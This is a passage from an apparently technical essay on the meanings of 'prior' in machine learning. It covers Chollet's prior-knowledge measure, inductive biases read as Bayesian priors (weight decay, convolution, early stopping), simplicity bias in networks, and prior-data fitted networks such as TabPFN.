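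Irrelevant knowledge has almost no effect on P. Suppose that the useful 700 bits are one item in a library of a million. A program can find them with an index number of about 20 bits, so H(Sol|IS) rises to 320 and P falls only to 0.68.

P enters the definition of intelligence as a cost. Leaving aside the weights that make different tasks comparable, a system's score on one task is

skill × GD / (P + E).

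E is experience, the relevant new information that the system received during training, as a fraction of H(Sol). GD is generalisation difficulty, the fraction of the solution still missing given both the initial system and the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training examples. Chollet averages the score over possible courses of training and over all the tasks of interest.

Built-in knowledge affects this score twice, because it raises P and lowers the maximum possible GD. If P is 0.7, GD can be at most 0.3, so with E at 0.2 the ratio GD/(P + E) cannot exceed 0.3/0.9, or one third. If P is 0.1 and E is the same, the limit is 0.9/0.3, or 3. A program that starts with the complete solution has a GD of zero, so it scores zero however well it performs.

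Chollet still considers prior knowledge useful. He attributes people's ability to learn from few examples to their inborn assumptions, and he recommends building core knowledge into AI systems. His formula lowers a system's score for prior knowledge so that nobody mistakes that knowledge for learning. However, the formula makes fewer distinctions than his three categories. IS includes the system's learning procedure, so any assumption in that procedure that helps to specify the solution raises P, even though he exempts meta-learning priors because he considers them part of intelligence itself.

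### How P differs from a prior distribution

A prior distribution assigns a probability to every possible solution, whereas P is a single number about one solution. Two systems could both have a P of 0.7 for the same task while containing different parts of the solution, so P alone does not determine which parts a system contains.

P also cannot fall below zero. A program can ignore the initial system and print the solution from scratch, so access to the system never makes the shortest program more than a few bits longer. As a result, P cannot show that a system's starting state is misleading. Suppose the task is to answer 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions, and a system starts with the wrong answer to every one. A program that reads the answers and reverses them might take 20 bits, which gives P = 0.98, so by this measure the system knows nearly everything even though it gets every question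 wrong.

A prior distribution can be badly wrong, and under Bayes' rule this leaves a learner worse off than having no opinion. Suppose a learner gives the wrong answer to each of 1,000 questions a probability of 99%. Its prior probability for the correct list of answers is then 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2⁻⁶⁶⁴⁴. A learner with no opinion, who gives each answer a probability of one half, gives the correct list 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. In Chollet's scheme, the misled system would lose points for needing more experience or ending up with less skill, rather than for its prior.

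P describes what an ideal reader could extract from the system, while a prior distribution describes what the learner itself expects. Chollet states that the system does not have to be able to produce the solution.

Coding theory approximately connects the two. Anyone can turn a probability distribution into a code with short codewords for probable messages and long ones for improbable messages. A message with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a distribution that gives the solution a probability of 2⁻³⁰⁰ also encodes it in 300 bits. If the initial system contains that distribution, a program can use it to decode those 300 bits and print the solution. H(Sol|IS) is then at most about 300, and P is at least about 0.7. The misled learner's distribution would need 6,644 bits to encode a list that takes only 1,000 bits to write out directly. A version of P based on the learner's own code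 would reflect this misleading start, because its value would be (1,000 − 6,644)/1,000, or about −5.6.

Researchers often convert between lengths and probabilities in this way. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), an earlier formal definition of intelligence, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter give an environment a weight of 2⁻ᴷ if its shortest description is K bits long. In *Possible Principles for Aligned Structure Learning Agents* (2024), Da Costa, Gavenčiak and colleagues point out that a model that makes the data most probable also describes them in the fewest bits. Their paper uses "prior" in both senses, for a distribution over models of the world and for the "core knowledge priors" that narrow down which models an agent should consider.

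The conversion between probability and program length is approximate partly because codewords have whole numbers of bits and the program needs a few extra bits to do the decoding. Converting program length back to probability has a bigger limitation. If H(Sol|IS) is 300, then Solomonoff's universal prior, on a computer that can read the initial system without adding to the program's length, gives the solution a probability of at least 2⁻³⁰⁰. But this is the distribution of someone studying the system. The system itself may have no distribution, or may assign a high probability to the wrong answer, as the one with the reversed answers does.

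### Why nobody can calculate P

No program can compute H for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to find and print the first string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction. Gurevich adds that no computable function stays within a fixed distance of H.

People can still find upper limits, because H(Sol) is no greater than the length of any program that prints the solution. These limits do not determine P, which depends on two such lengths. Someone whose best programs take 1,000 and 300 bits would report a P of 0.7. If the shortest program that prints the solution from scratch takes 400 bits, and the 300 figure is correct, the true value is only 0.25.

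The choice of programming language also matters, as it does for Solomonoff's prior. Gurevich shows that changing the language can move generalisation difficulty from near 0 to near 1, and the same arithmetic applies to P. If another language adds a million bits to both lengths in the example, P falls from 0.7 to 700/1,001,000, or about 0.0007. More data cannot reduce this difference, because the solution to a given task has a fixed length.

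P also leaves out computing time. The shortest program for perfect chess is probably little more than the rules and an instruction to search every possible continuation, which no real computer could finish. By this measure, someone who has just learned the rules is already very close to perfect play. Chollet acknowledges that his definition covers only the efficient use of information, and suggests that others could add terms for time, energy or risk.

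Gurevich concludes that the mathematics can inspire Chollet's approach but is not its foundation. That seems right, and Chollet's practical advice does not depend on the formula. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* he calls it "generally impractical to fully quantify prior knowledge" and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, using tests that come with a list of every prior they require.

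The ARC Prize Foundation uses program length, in a rougher way, to check that the game-like environments in *ARC-AGI-3* differ from one another. If a single program can solve two environments and is at least 50% shorter than their separate solutions combined, the designers suspect the two are too similar. This check is feasible because it uses actual programs instead of the shortest possible ones, but it compares tasks and does not measure anyone's prior knowledge.

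### Start-up software

The broad sense of "prior" is useful even without a formula. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) use the term "start-up software" for abilities that appear early in childhood and make later learning faster. They focus on intuitive physics, such as the expectation that objects are solid and move along smooth paths, and intuitive psychology, such as the expectation that agents have goals.

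Their main example is Frostbite, an Atari game from 1983. The player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes while avoiding birds, bears and the water. A neural network called DQN, which learned from the screen and the score, trained on 924 hours of play. It reached less than 10% of the level of a professional gamer who had practised for about two hours. Improved versions reached up to 96%, but they also needed a great deal of practice, and one was still close to random play after two hours.

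Two of the researchers, Tomer Ullman and Joshua Tenenbaum, then tried the game informally. Each watched about two minutes of expert play on video and practised for no more than 20 minutes. Their best scores were 7,810 and 6,710, against the professional's average of 4,335. Lake and colleagues suggest that intuitive psychology helps people learn from such videos. A viewer who sees the expert avoid the birds can infer that they are dangerous without losing a life, whereas DQN could learn about birds only through its own play.

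A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because people come to the game with years of relevant experience and the network starts from scratch. Lake and colleagues agreed, and replied that this was another way of putting their point. They take no position on whether the start-up software is innate, learned or a mixture, since a person has it before the game begins either way. Chollet could not leave the question open, because his formula requires a starting point that separates priors from experience.

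The Frostbite comparison shows that prior knowledge can save hundreds of hours of practice, but it cannot show how much of the saving is due to intuitive physics or psychology, because adults also know what an igloo is and that polar bears are dangerous. *ARC-AGI-3* bans letters, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go" in an attempt to exclude this sort of cultural knowledge.

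Lake and colleagues are also open-minded about the form of this knowledge. They find promising the idea that people run a rough physics simulation in their heads, like the one in a video game. Models of this kind closely match adults' predictions about whether a tower of blocks will fall. A modeller can put prior distributions on uncertain quantities such as a block's weight, but much of the knowledge is in the simulator's rules for how blocks move. A neural network called PhysNet learned to judge from images whether a tower would fall, and did better than people on synthetic images. However, it needed 100,000 to 200,000 training scenes and handled only towers of two to four cubes.

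### Marcus's case for building in more

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, wants AI researchers to build more knowledge into their systems. Marcus (2020) argues in *The Next Decade in AI* that the more a learner knows at the outset, the fewer hypotheses it has to search. If each yes-or-no answer halves the list of possible rules, a learner with 1,024 possible rules needs ten answers to find the right one. If it knows from the start that only 32 are possible, it needs five.

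The argument assumes that the right rule is among the 32. Marcus's candidates for built-in knowledge are fairly unlikely to exclude it. He wants systems to start with frameworks for time, space and causality, and sees no reason for each system to learn anew that objects continue to exist when hidden.

Marcus's best example of success is convolution, a design for networks that process images. A convolutional network applies the same small detector at every position, so whatever it learns about an edge in one corner also applies everywhere else. A detector for a patch of five by five pixels has 25 adjustable weights, however large the image is. In 1989 Yann LeCun showed that a network with this structure recognised handwritten digits more accurately than a simpler network without it. Marcus calls convolution an "innate prior", by which he means that the designers put it there and the network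 did not learn it. Convolution limits which functions the network can represent, so it belongs to the hypothesis space and is not a probability distribution.

Some of the knowledge Marcus has in mind resembles a probability distribution even less. With Ernest Davis and Noah Frazier-Logue, he wrote a set of logical axioms about containers, such as that two objects cannot overlap in space and that a closed container completely surrounds a cavity. These axioms have no probabilities attached. A robot with them could perhaps work out how to use a kettle with a hidden spout. Marcus suggests that some of the axioms could be built in and others learned, but says he knows of no system that can learn such axioms.

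Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, disagreed about how much to build in when they debated in December 2019. Bengio accepted convolution because it takes only "three lines of code", but was wary of priors that need more than a few bits to specify. Marcus answered that biological priors are not limited in this way. More than 90% of human genes are active in brain development, many only in particular areas. The genome is too small to specify every connection between neurons, but it does not have to, because it contains rules for growing a brain, and a compact set of rules can produce a complex structure. Computers, with their gigabytes of memory, have room for even more built-in structure.

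This answers the worry about size well, and it is compatible with Chollet's point that selection works slowly, since animals have been evolving for hundreds of millions of years. But it shows only that there is room for innate knowledge. Evidence that the knowledge is there has to come from infants and animals. The argument also doesn't show that machines need built-in knowledge. Marcus supported that claim largely with the failures of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and those failures are a poor guide to current systems. He also accepts that people learn most of what they know, such as that boats tend to sink if they have a hole below the waterline.

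Marcus says that every neural network is "filled with priors", and he counts among them the number of layers, the pattern of connections, the learning rule and the way the inputs are encoded. In this broad sense every learner has priors, so saying that a system has them conveys nothing until someone specifies which ones. Marcus complains that few of a typical network's priors are about concepts such as objects or causes. Elsewhere in the same paper he uses the word in a way that a statistician would recognise. He writes that vaguely car-like ripples on water are probably just ripples, but that "we might change our priors" when watching a gangster film.

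## The view that every inductive bias amounts to a prior distribution

On the third view of the word "prior", the "priors" that Marcus finds in neural networks, such as the number of layers and the learning rule, amount to a probability distribution, though few of them look like one. Whatever makes a learner favour some answers over others has the same effect as giving those answers a higher prior probability, so one can describe the learner by the prior distribution that would have that effect.

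According to *To Bayes or Not To Bayes?* (2018), an "overwhelmingly large number" of learning machines have a Bayesian formulation, "often directly or after simple transformations". The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) describes inductive biases, from a Bayesian perspective, as assumptions about the desired function made before any observations. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) more cautiously counts Bayesian priors as one way to create a "soft inductive bias", his term for any preference among solutions that fit the data equally well.

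The view concerns what a learner computes rather than how. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Cognitive scientists who use Bayesian models usually place the prior at the level of the problem. At that level, a network can have a prior even if it stores no probabilities for hypotheses.

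### From predictions to a prior

A Bayesian learner's assumptions can be in the likelihood as well as the prior. The two learners who disagreed about the next toss after HHHHHTTTTT had the same Beta(1, 1) prior, so their disagreement came from their likelihoods. This limits a quick argument for the view, which holds that data enter Bayes' rule only through the likelihood, so every other influence on the learner must be in the prior. The argument works only if each hypothesis already specifies everything about the data, which leaves no separate likelihood to choose.

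A better argument starts from the learner's predictions. If a learner gives a probability to each next observation, multiplying those probabilities along a sequence gives the probability of the whole sequence. Sterkenburg notes this correspondence between prediction rules and probability distributions. The earlier program, which starts from 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way towards the observed frequency of heads, gives heads a probability of 0.5 on the first toss and 0.55 after one or two heads in a row. It therefore gives the sequence HHH a probability of 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.151. A Bayesian whose prior consisted of the probabilities calculated this way for all eight sequences of three tosses would make the same predictions as the program at every toss.

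This is a prior over sequences, however, not over the coin's chance of heads. No prior over that chance could reproduce the program's probabilities, because under any such prior the order of the tosses makes no difference to a sequence's probability. The program gives HHT a probability of about 0.124 and HTH about 0.113.

Such a complete translation adds little information, because it only restates what the learner would do in every case. Sterkenburg cites a 2001 argument by Albert that Bayesianism is empty, since one can reconstruct any conclusion afterwards as the result of a Bayesian inference. Sterkenburg thinks this is a fair objection to attempts to describe learners, but not to accounts of how people ought to reason. A translation is informative when it gives a prior that is simpler than the learner's full list of predictions and that someone could have written down before seeing the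 data.

### Weight decay

The neatest translation is of weight decay, a common way to stop a network from fitting noise. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the network fits the data. Weight decay adds a penalty for large weights, so training minimises

loss(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The name comes from gradient descent, the usual training method, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. With the penalty, each step also shrinks every weight by a fixed percentage.

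Now suppose the loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood, and give each weight an independent normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The prior density is proportional to exp(−λ‖w‖²/2), so its negative logarithm is (λ/2)‖w‖² plus a constant. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule gives

−ln p(w | data) = −ln p(data | w) + (λ/2)‖w‖² + constant.

Apart from the constant, the right side is the penalised loss, so the weights that minimise it have the highest posterior density. If the loss for a single weight is ½(w − 2)² and λ is 1, the penalised loss is lowest at w = 1, halfway between the prior's centre at 0 and the value that fits the data best, 2.

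The variance of the matching prior depends on how the loss is scaled. Many programs minimise the average loss per example instead of the total, and with n examples the variance is then 1/(nλ). A programmer who keeps λ at 0.01 while going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 reduces the variance of the implied prior from 0.1 to 0.001, perhaps without noticing.

Other penalties correspond to other priors. Wilson fits curves with a polynomial and adds a penalty of γʲwⱼ² for the coefficient of xʲ, with γ greater than 1. This corresponds to a normal prior with variance 1/(2γʲ). If γ is 2, the variance is 1/2 for the constant term and 1/2,048 for the coefficient of x¹⁰. The polynomial can still bend sharply, but only if the data require it. On three test problems, a 15th-order polynomial with such a penalty predicted at least as well as both the same polynomial without a penalty and a second-order polynomial,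 whatever the number of examples.

Wilson uses the same example to dispute the claim in Christopher Bishop's textbook that Bayesian model comparison favours polynomials of intermediate order. Wilson attributes that result to a prior with the same variance for every coefficient, under which a high-order polynomial is unlikely to generate the data. With variances that shrink as the order rises, the comparison could favour a polynomial of any order.

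### Convolution as a prior that no data can move

A layer that connects every pixel of a 28 × 28 image to every unit of a 28 × 28 output has 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights, while a convolutional layer with a 3 × 3 filter has nine. *Convolutional Networks*, a set of notes on a textbook chapter, describes the convolutional layer as the full layer with two restrictions. Each unit must have the same weights as its neighbour, shifted by one position, and every weight outside a small patch must be zero. If the image is surrounded by a border of zeros, 607,932 of the weights are fixed at zero and the other 6,724 share nine values.

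The textbook *Deep Learning*, by Bengio, Courville and Goodfellow, calls this an "infinitely strong prior". Ghodsi, in lecture slides also titled *Deep Learning*, defines a weak prior as one with high entropy, such as a normal distribution with a large variance. Reducing the variance strengthens the prior, and in the limit all the probability is on weights that obey the restrictions exactly. All other weights have zero probability, so no number of images can make the layer treat the top of a picture differently from the bottom. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, calls a model that rules out some hypotheses in this way a "special model", and says that effectively all current machine-learning models are special models.

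But the translation is incomplete, because the layer's structure determines where the prior is zero but not how probability is spread over the nine remaining weights. Getting a distribution over those weights requires something more, such as weight decay.

*Convolutional Neural Networks*, a chapter of an online textbook, isolates the effect of the convolutional bias with an experiment that applies the same shuffle to the pixels of every training and test image. A fully connected network performs equally well on the shuffled images because it treats every pixel alike before training. A convolutional network loses the benefit of assuming that neighbouring pixels belong together, so retraining it on shuffled images shows how much that assumption contributes.

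Wilson prefers a softer version. One could start with a fully connected layer and penalise the weights that a convolution would lack and the differences between weights that it would share. As the penalties grow, the layer approaches a convolution. Wilson describes 2021 experiments in which Finzi and colleagues compared soft and hard assumptions about symmetry. A soft preference for treating rotated molecules alike worked as well as a hard constraint. When the data had only approximate symmetry or none, the soft version did much better.

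Even a hard constraint on a network's weights may not fully constrain the function it computes. Designers use convolution so that shifting an image shifts the network's response by the same amount. In practice, coarse sampling inside the network causes distortions that break this property. Wilson reports that vision transformers, which lack this constraint, can respond more consistently to shifts after training than convolutional networks do.

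### From random weights to a prior over functions

Many sets of weights can produce the same function, meaning the same mapping from inputs to outputs. For example, a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, might output 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than zero, and 0 otherwise. The weights (2, 1) and (5, 3) both make it output 1 whenever at least one input is 1.

Suppose someone draws the two weights independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. The output for (0, 0) is always 0, so the other three inputs leave eight conceivable functions, and their probabilities are far from equal.

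| When the unit outputs 1 | Weights that produce this | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| At least one input is 1 | Both positive | 1/4 |
| Never | Both negative | 1/4 |
| The first input is 1 | w₁ positive, w₂ negative and smaller in size | 1/8 |
| The second input is 1 | w₂ positive, w₁ negative and smaller in size | 1/8 |
| Only the first input is 1 | w₁ positive, w₂ negative and larger in size | 1/8 |
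| Only the second input is 1 | w₂ positive, w₁ negative and larger in size | 1/8 |
| Both inputs are 1 | None | 0 |
| Exactly one input is 1 | None | 0 |

The last column is a prior over functions. Doubling the standard deviation of the weights would leave it unchanged, because each function depends only on the signs and relative sizes of the weights. Two different priors over weights can therefore give the same prior over functions.

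Suppose the learner sees that the input (1, 0) should give 1. Three functions in the table agree with this, and Bayes' rule gives them posterior probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The probability that (1, 1) also gives 1 is 3/4. Someone could estimate the same probability by drawing many random pairs of weights, discarding the pairs that fail on the example, and calculating what fraction of the rest output 1 for (1, 1).

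Programmers start a network's training from random weights, so the same construction applies to real networks. A function's prior probability is the share of random initial weights that make the network compute it. Programmers can also use meta-learning to choose the initial weights, which changes this prior. Wilson writes that, from a Bayesian perspective, the prior over functions controls how a model generalises. The prior over weights matters only through the functions it produces.

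For most networks nobody can write this prior down, but it becomes simple when the layers are extremely wide. Radford Neal worked out the case of one hidden layer in the 1990s. Each hidden unit adds a small random amount to the output, and the sum of many such amounts follows a normal distribution. The outputs for any collection of inputs are then jointly normal, which makes the prior over functions a Gaussian process. Later researchers extended the result to networks with many layers.

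A Gaussian process with mean zero is fully specified by how strongly its outputs for each pair of inputs vary together. One example is a network with a single very wide layer of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. If the network's weights are independent normal draws and it has no constant terms, the correlation between two outputs depends only on the angle between the inputs. The correlation is 0.99 at 10 degrees, 0.61 at 60 degrees, 0.32 at 90 degrees, and zero for opposite inputs.

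Applying Bayes' rule then takes only ordinary algebra. Suppose two inputs of equal length are 60 degrees apart, and the outputs have a prior standard deviation of 1. After seeing an output of exactly 1 for one input, the learner predicts 0.61 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.79. The learner generalises sensibly from one example even though it has infinitely many weights. Wilson notes that Gaussian processes often compare most favourably with other methods on small data sets.

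### Early stopping

*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* acknowledges that learning algorithms can have biases of their own. One example is early stopping, in which the programmer stops training before the network fits its data as closely as it can.

The effect is easy to calculate for one weight with the loss (c/2)(w − w*)². Here w* is the value that fits the data best, and the curvature c measures how quickly the loss rises on either side of it. Gradient descent with step size η starts at zero and closes a fraction ηc of the remaining distance at each step. After t steps,

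w = [1 − (1 − ηc)ᵗ] w*.

Weight decay with full training would instead give w = [c/(c + λ)] w*. The two agree when

λ = c(1 − ηc)ᵗ / [1 − (1 − ηc)ᵗ].

With a step size of 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Curvature | Distance covered in 10 steps | Equivalent λ after 10 steps | Equivalent λ after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.45 |

Early stopping therefore behaves like a normal prior centred on the starting point, but with a different variance in each direction. Training for longer changes the ratio between the variances as well as their overall size. If the curvature is between 10 and 20, an odd number of steps takes the weight past w*, a result that no normal prior centred on zero could produce.

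The curvature also depends on the data. When a program fits a line through the origin by minimising half the total squared error, the curvature is the sum of the squared inputs, so duplicating every example would double it. If the curvature rises from 1 to 2, the equivalent λ after 10 steps falls from 0.54 to 0.24, so the implied prior is weaker. But a prior distribution over the line's slope should not change because someone has collected more measurements.

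The coin program errs in the other direction. The prior that matches its answer is Beta(45, 45) after 8 heads in 10 tosses, but Beta(4,500, 4,500) after 800 heads in 1,000. Calling early stopping "a prior" is accurate for one data set and one number of steps, but readers would expect a prior to be more stable.

### Are networks biased towards simple functions?

Researchers have used the prior over functions to help explain why large networks often predict new cases well, even though they can fit almost any labels, including random ones. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether a bias towards simple functions explains this.

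Mingard and colleagues chose a problem small enough to analyse in detail. The inputs were the 128 possible strings of seven bits, and a function labels each string 0 or 1, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The main network had ten layers of 40 units each. They drew 100 million random settings of its weights and recorded the resulting functions. They measured a function's complexity by how well a method related to Lempel-Ziv compression, which exploits repetition, could shorten its list of 128 labels.

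Simple functions came up far more often than complex ones, as in earlier studies. The new step was to vary this bias. With the S-shaped *tanh* units used in the main experiments, drawing the initial weights from a wider distribution weakens the preference for simple functions, so the team could compare networks with the same structure but different priors. The wider distribution makes hardly any difference with ReLU units.

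They trained the networks on 64 of the strings and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the rest. When the target function was simple, networks with a narrow spread of initial weights made far fewer errors than networks with a spread eight times as wide, but both did badly when the target was very complex.

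Even with the widest spread, which gave the weaker bias, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. But each had a probability of only about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, and complex functions are far more numerous. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so if each has a probability proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely. The researchers found close to this with the narrow spread. If each function's probability fell only as 2^(−K/2), functions with complexity 100 would together be about 34 million times as probable as those with complexity 50.

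Mingard and colleagues then used Bayes' rule to predict what trained networks would learn. A function that is wrong on a tenth of all inputs has about a one in 850 chance (0.9⁶⁴) of getting all 64 training examples right. They combined such likelihoods, taken from the most accurate functions at each level of complexity, with the prior measured from random weights. The predictions matched the main trends in 1,000 training runs for each target and training-set size. Exact calculations for infinitely wide networks, in a similar set-up with squared error, also came close to the results for the small network.

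The spread of the initial weights sets both the prior and the point where gradient descent begins, so it could also affect training in ways unrelated to the prior. Since the prior alone predicts most of the result, these other effects are probably secondary here. Wilson also cites Chiang and colleagues, who drew random weights until they found some that fit the training data. These networks could compete with ones trained by gradient descent, which suggests that much of the bias is in the network's structure.

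The evidence from larger problems is less direct because the researchers could not calculate the likelihoods. On handwritten digits and small colour photographs, a wider spread of initial weights again led to more errors on new images. The researchers also distinguish why large networks generalise at all from why some generalise better than others. They expect the training method to matter for the second question, because it lets networks learn useful features of the data. They suspect that much of the progress in models such as GPT-4 came from biases of this sort.

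Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but thinks it can "only be a starting point" for an explanation. The prior resembles one associated with a particular compression method, but that does not make it the uniquely correct prior for learning, and its resemblance to Solomonoff's prior adds no justification. One still has to say which data suit the bias. Mingard and colleagues do some of this by varying the complexity of the target, but this does not explain why photographs, speech and scientific measurements should suit the same bias.

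Any measure of simplicity also depends on a choice of description language, as Solomonoff's prior does. Mingard and colleagues report similar results with other measures of complexity, which gives some support to their choice of method, but those measures depend on a description language too.

A preference for simplicity can even be harmful. A network trained to recognise cows might learn to recognise grass instead, because grass is easier to recognise and works on most of its pictures. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends distrusting simple solutions to problems that engineers have failed to solve for decades. One of its methods uses a small network to detect such shortcuts. The paper calls this distrust both a "prior" and an "inductive bias", although the method requires no distribution over hypotheses.

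### What the translation loses

More than one prior may fit a learner's answers. Suppose a program estimates a coin's chance of heads as (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). This is the mean of the posterior under a flat Beta(1, 1) prior and also the peak of the posterior under a Beta(2, 2) prior. These two calculations give the same estimate for every possible set of tosses, so nobody can tell from the estimates which prior, if either, the program has.

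The peak of a posterior also depends on how the unknown quantity is expressed. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, a flat prior gives a posterior that peaks at a chance of 0.8. Plotted against the log-odds, the same posterior peaks at a chance of 0.75. Changing the scale stretches it unevenly, which moves the peak but leaves the probability of any range of chances unchanged. The most probable weights of a network also depend on how the weights are expressed, and they need not produce the most probable function.

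The prior also isn't always fixed before the data arrive. Programmers commonly try several values of λ, or several stopping times, and keep whichever predicts a held-out set of examples best. The resulting "prior" depends partly on those examples, so it no longer describes what the learner assumed at the start, though this doesn't make the method a bad one.

Sometimes the prior belongs only to the person analysing the learner. Wilson presents a formula that limits a trained network's error on new cases. With 95% confidence, the error rate exceeds the rate on n training examples by at most

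√[(ln(1/P) + ln 20) / (2n)],

where P is the prior probability of the function that the network learned. For 50,000 examples, a P of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ gives a margin of 8 percentage points, and 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ gives 26. The analyst must choose the prior without looking at the training data, but the network need not use it. A poor choice only makes the limit less informative. In one case that Wilson cites, a prior favouring compressible networks guaranteed an error below 16.6% on small colour photographs, for a network with millions of weights.

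Weight decay, interpreted as a prior, also keeps only one point of the posterior, its peak. Suppose a weight has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and each measurement of it has a variance of 1. A single measurement of 2 puts the peak of the posterior at 1, with a standard deviation of 0.71. A hundred measurements that average 1.01 also put the peak at 1, but with a standard deviation of 0.10. A Bayesian would be far more confident in the second case, but a program trained with weight decay stores only the value 1 in both.

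Ordinary networks are often overconfident, which is one reason researchers build Bayesian neural networks that keep a distribution over the weights. Arbel and colleagues warn that this usually takes much more computation, and that for large networks the distribution has to be approximated.

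## Whether training on samples from a prior gives a network that prior

Researchers usually infer the prior that corresponds to a learner's bias from the learner's behavior. They can also choose a prior distribution, draw many tasks from it and train a network on those tasks, so they know which prior the network should acquire. A short proof shows that one kind of network does acquire the chosen prior. Researchers disagree about whether another kind acquires that prior, a different one, or none.

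### Prior-data fitted networks

To train a network to predict coin tosses from a flat prior, a program draws a chance of heads, θ, uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulates eleven tosses with it. The network receives the first ten tosses, but not θ, and outputs a probability of heads for the eleventh. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. The program repeats this for millions of coins, each with a new θ. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, call a network trained this way a prior-data fitted network, or PFN.

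Among the simulated coins that land heads eight times in the first ten tosses, three-quarters land heads on the eleventh. This matches the probability calculated from the flat prior in the first coin example. If the network answers q for all these coins, its average loss is −0.75 ln q − 0.25 ln(1 − q). The lowest possible loss is 0.562, at q = 0.75. Answering 0.8, the observed frequency, gives 0.570. The network therefore does best by giving the Bayesian answer, although nobody has programmed Bayes' rule into it.

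The same holds for any prior. Let p(y) be the Bayesian prediction for a hidden value y, given the data that the network receives, and let q(y) be the network's prediction. Over all the simulated tasks that produce those data, the average loss is

−Σ p(y) ln q(y) = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln [p(y)/q(y)].

The first term on the right does not depend on the network. The second is never negative and is zero only if q equals p. The Bayesian prediction averages over all the hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and the network matches that average without calculating a posterior.

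The proof assumes that the network can represent the Bayesian prediction and that training finds the minimum. It also covers only data that the prior could have produced. If a network is trained on records of ten tosses, the proof doesn't guarantee that it will make the Bayesian prediction for a record of a thousand.

Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and a new data set affects the answer only as an input. Müller and colleagues tested the PFN on Gaussian processes, for which they could calculate the exact answer. Its averages and confidence intervals were nearly identical to the exact ones, and the match improved with more training. They then put a prior on the settings of the Gaussian process as well, which makes an exact calculation impossible. The PFN came closer to the right answer than two standard approximations and was more than 200 times as fast.

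Other comparisons with exact answers agree, within limits. *Universal priors* (2026) reports that a trained network came very close to the exact Bayesian estimate in problems built from two, five or ten candidate distributions. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) also found a good approximation, but it got worse as the data had more dimensions or the prior had more components.

The best-known PFN is TabPFN, which fills in a missing column of a table. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 100 million artificial tables. A program makes each table by generating a random network of causes and effects and giving each link a function, such as a small neural network or a decision tree. It then adds noise and uses some of the resulting quantities as columns. Training took two weeks on eight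 graphics processors but only had to be done once. On real classification tables with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN needed 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest rival methods tuned for four hours.

This prior is a probability distribution even on the strict view, although nobody could write an equation for it, and anyone can check it by looking at tables drawn from it. TabPFN's success on real tables is evidence that the prior suits them. The evidence that a PFN follows its prior is the proof and the comparisons with exact answers.

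A prior-data fitted network (PFN) has its prior in the sense that it predicts as a Bayesian with that prior would, but the prior is written down only in the program that generated the training tasks. *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (Rochussen and Fortuin, 2026) makes this point about neural processes, a closely related family of networks. These networks go straight from data to predictions, and their prior is implicit, so nobody can evaluate it or sample from it directly.

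### Distilling a prior over languages

Unlike a PFN, most networks learn from new data by changing their weights. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) tried to give a chosen prior to a network that learns in this usual way.

Their test case was formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule. The language (AB)⁺, for example, contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. In *One model for the learning of language*, Yang and Piantadosi (2022) had built a Bayesian learner that assembles such rules from a few general operations, with a prior that favours short rules. It can learn many formal languages from ten or fewer strings, but searching for rules takes too long on a large body of English.

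McCoy and Griffiths first defined a prior over languages, using operations such as joining two strings, choosing between them, and repeating a string any number of times. A language has a high prior probability if its definition needs few operations. They then drew 25,000 languages from this prior and generated strings from each. Finally, they used these languages for meta-learning, which here meant finding initial weights from which a network could learn a new language quickly.

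The meta-learning method was MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), which Chelsea Finn and colleagues published in 2017. In each round, the program trains a copy of the network on strings from one language and tests the copy on other strings from that language. The program then adjusts the original network's weights so that a copy trained in the same way would do better, and discards the copy. After 25,000 rounds, the original network's weights are the starting point for learning new languages.

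McCoy and Griffiths tested the meta-learned network on the 56 languages that Yang and Piantadosi had used, none of which appeared in the meta-learning. They scored the network by comparing its 25 most probable strings with the 25 most probable strings in the language. To reach a given score, the meta-learned network needed about as many examples as the Bayesian learner, while a standard network with random initial weights needed about ten times as many. The meta-learned network took at most five minutes per language, while the Bayesian learner took between one minute and seven days.

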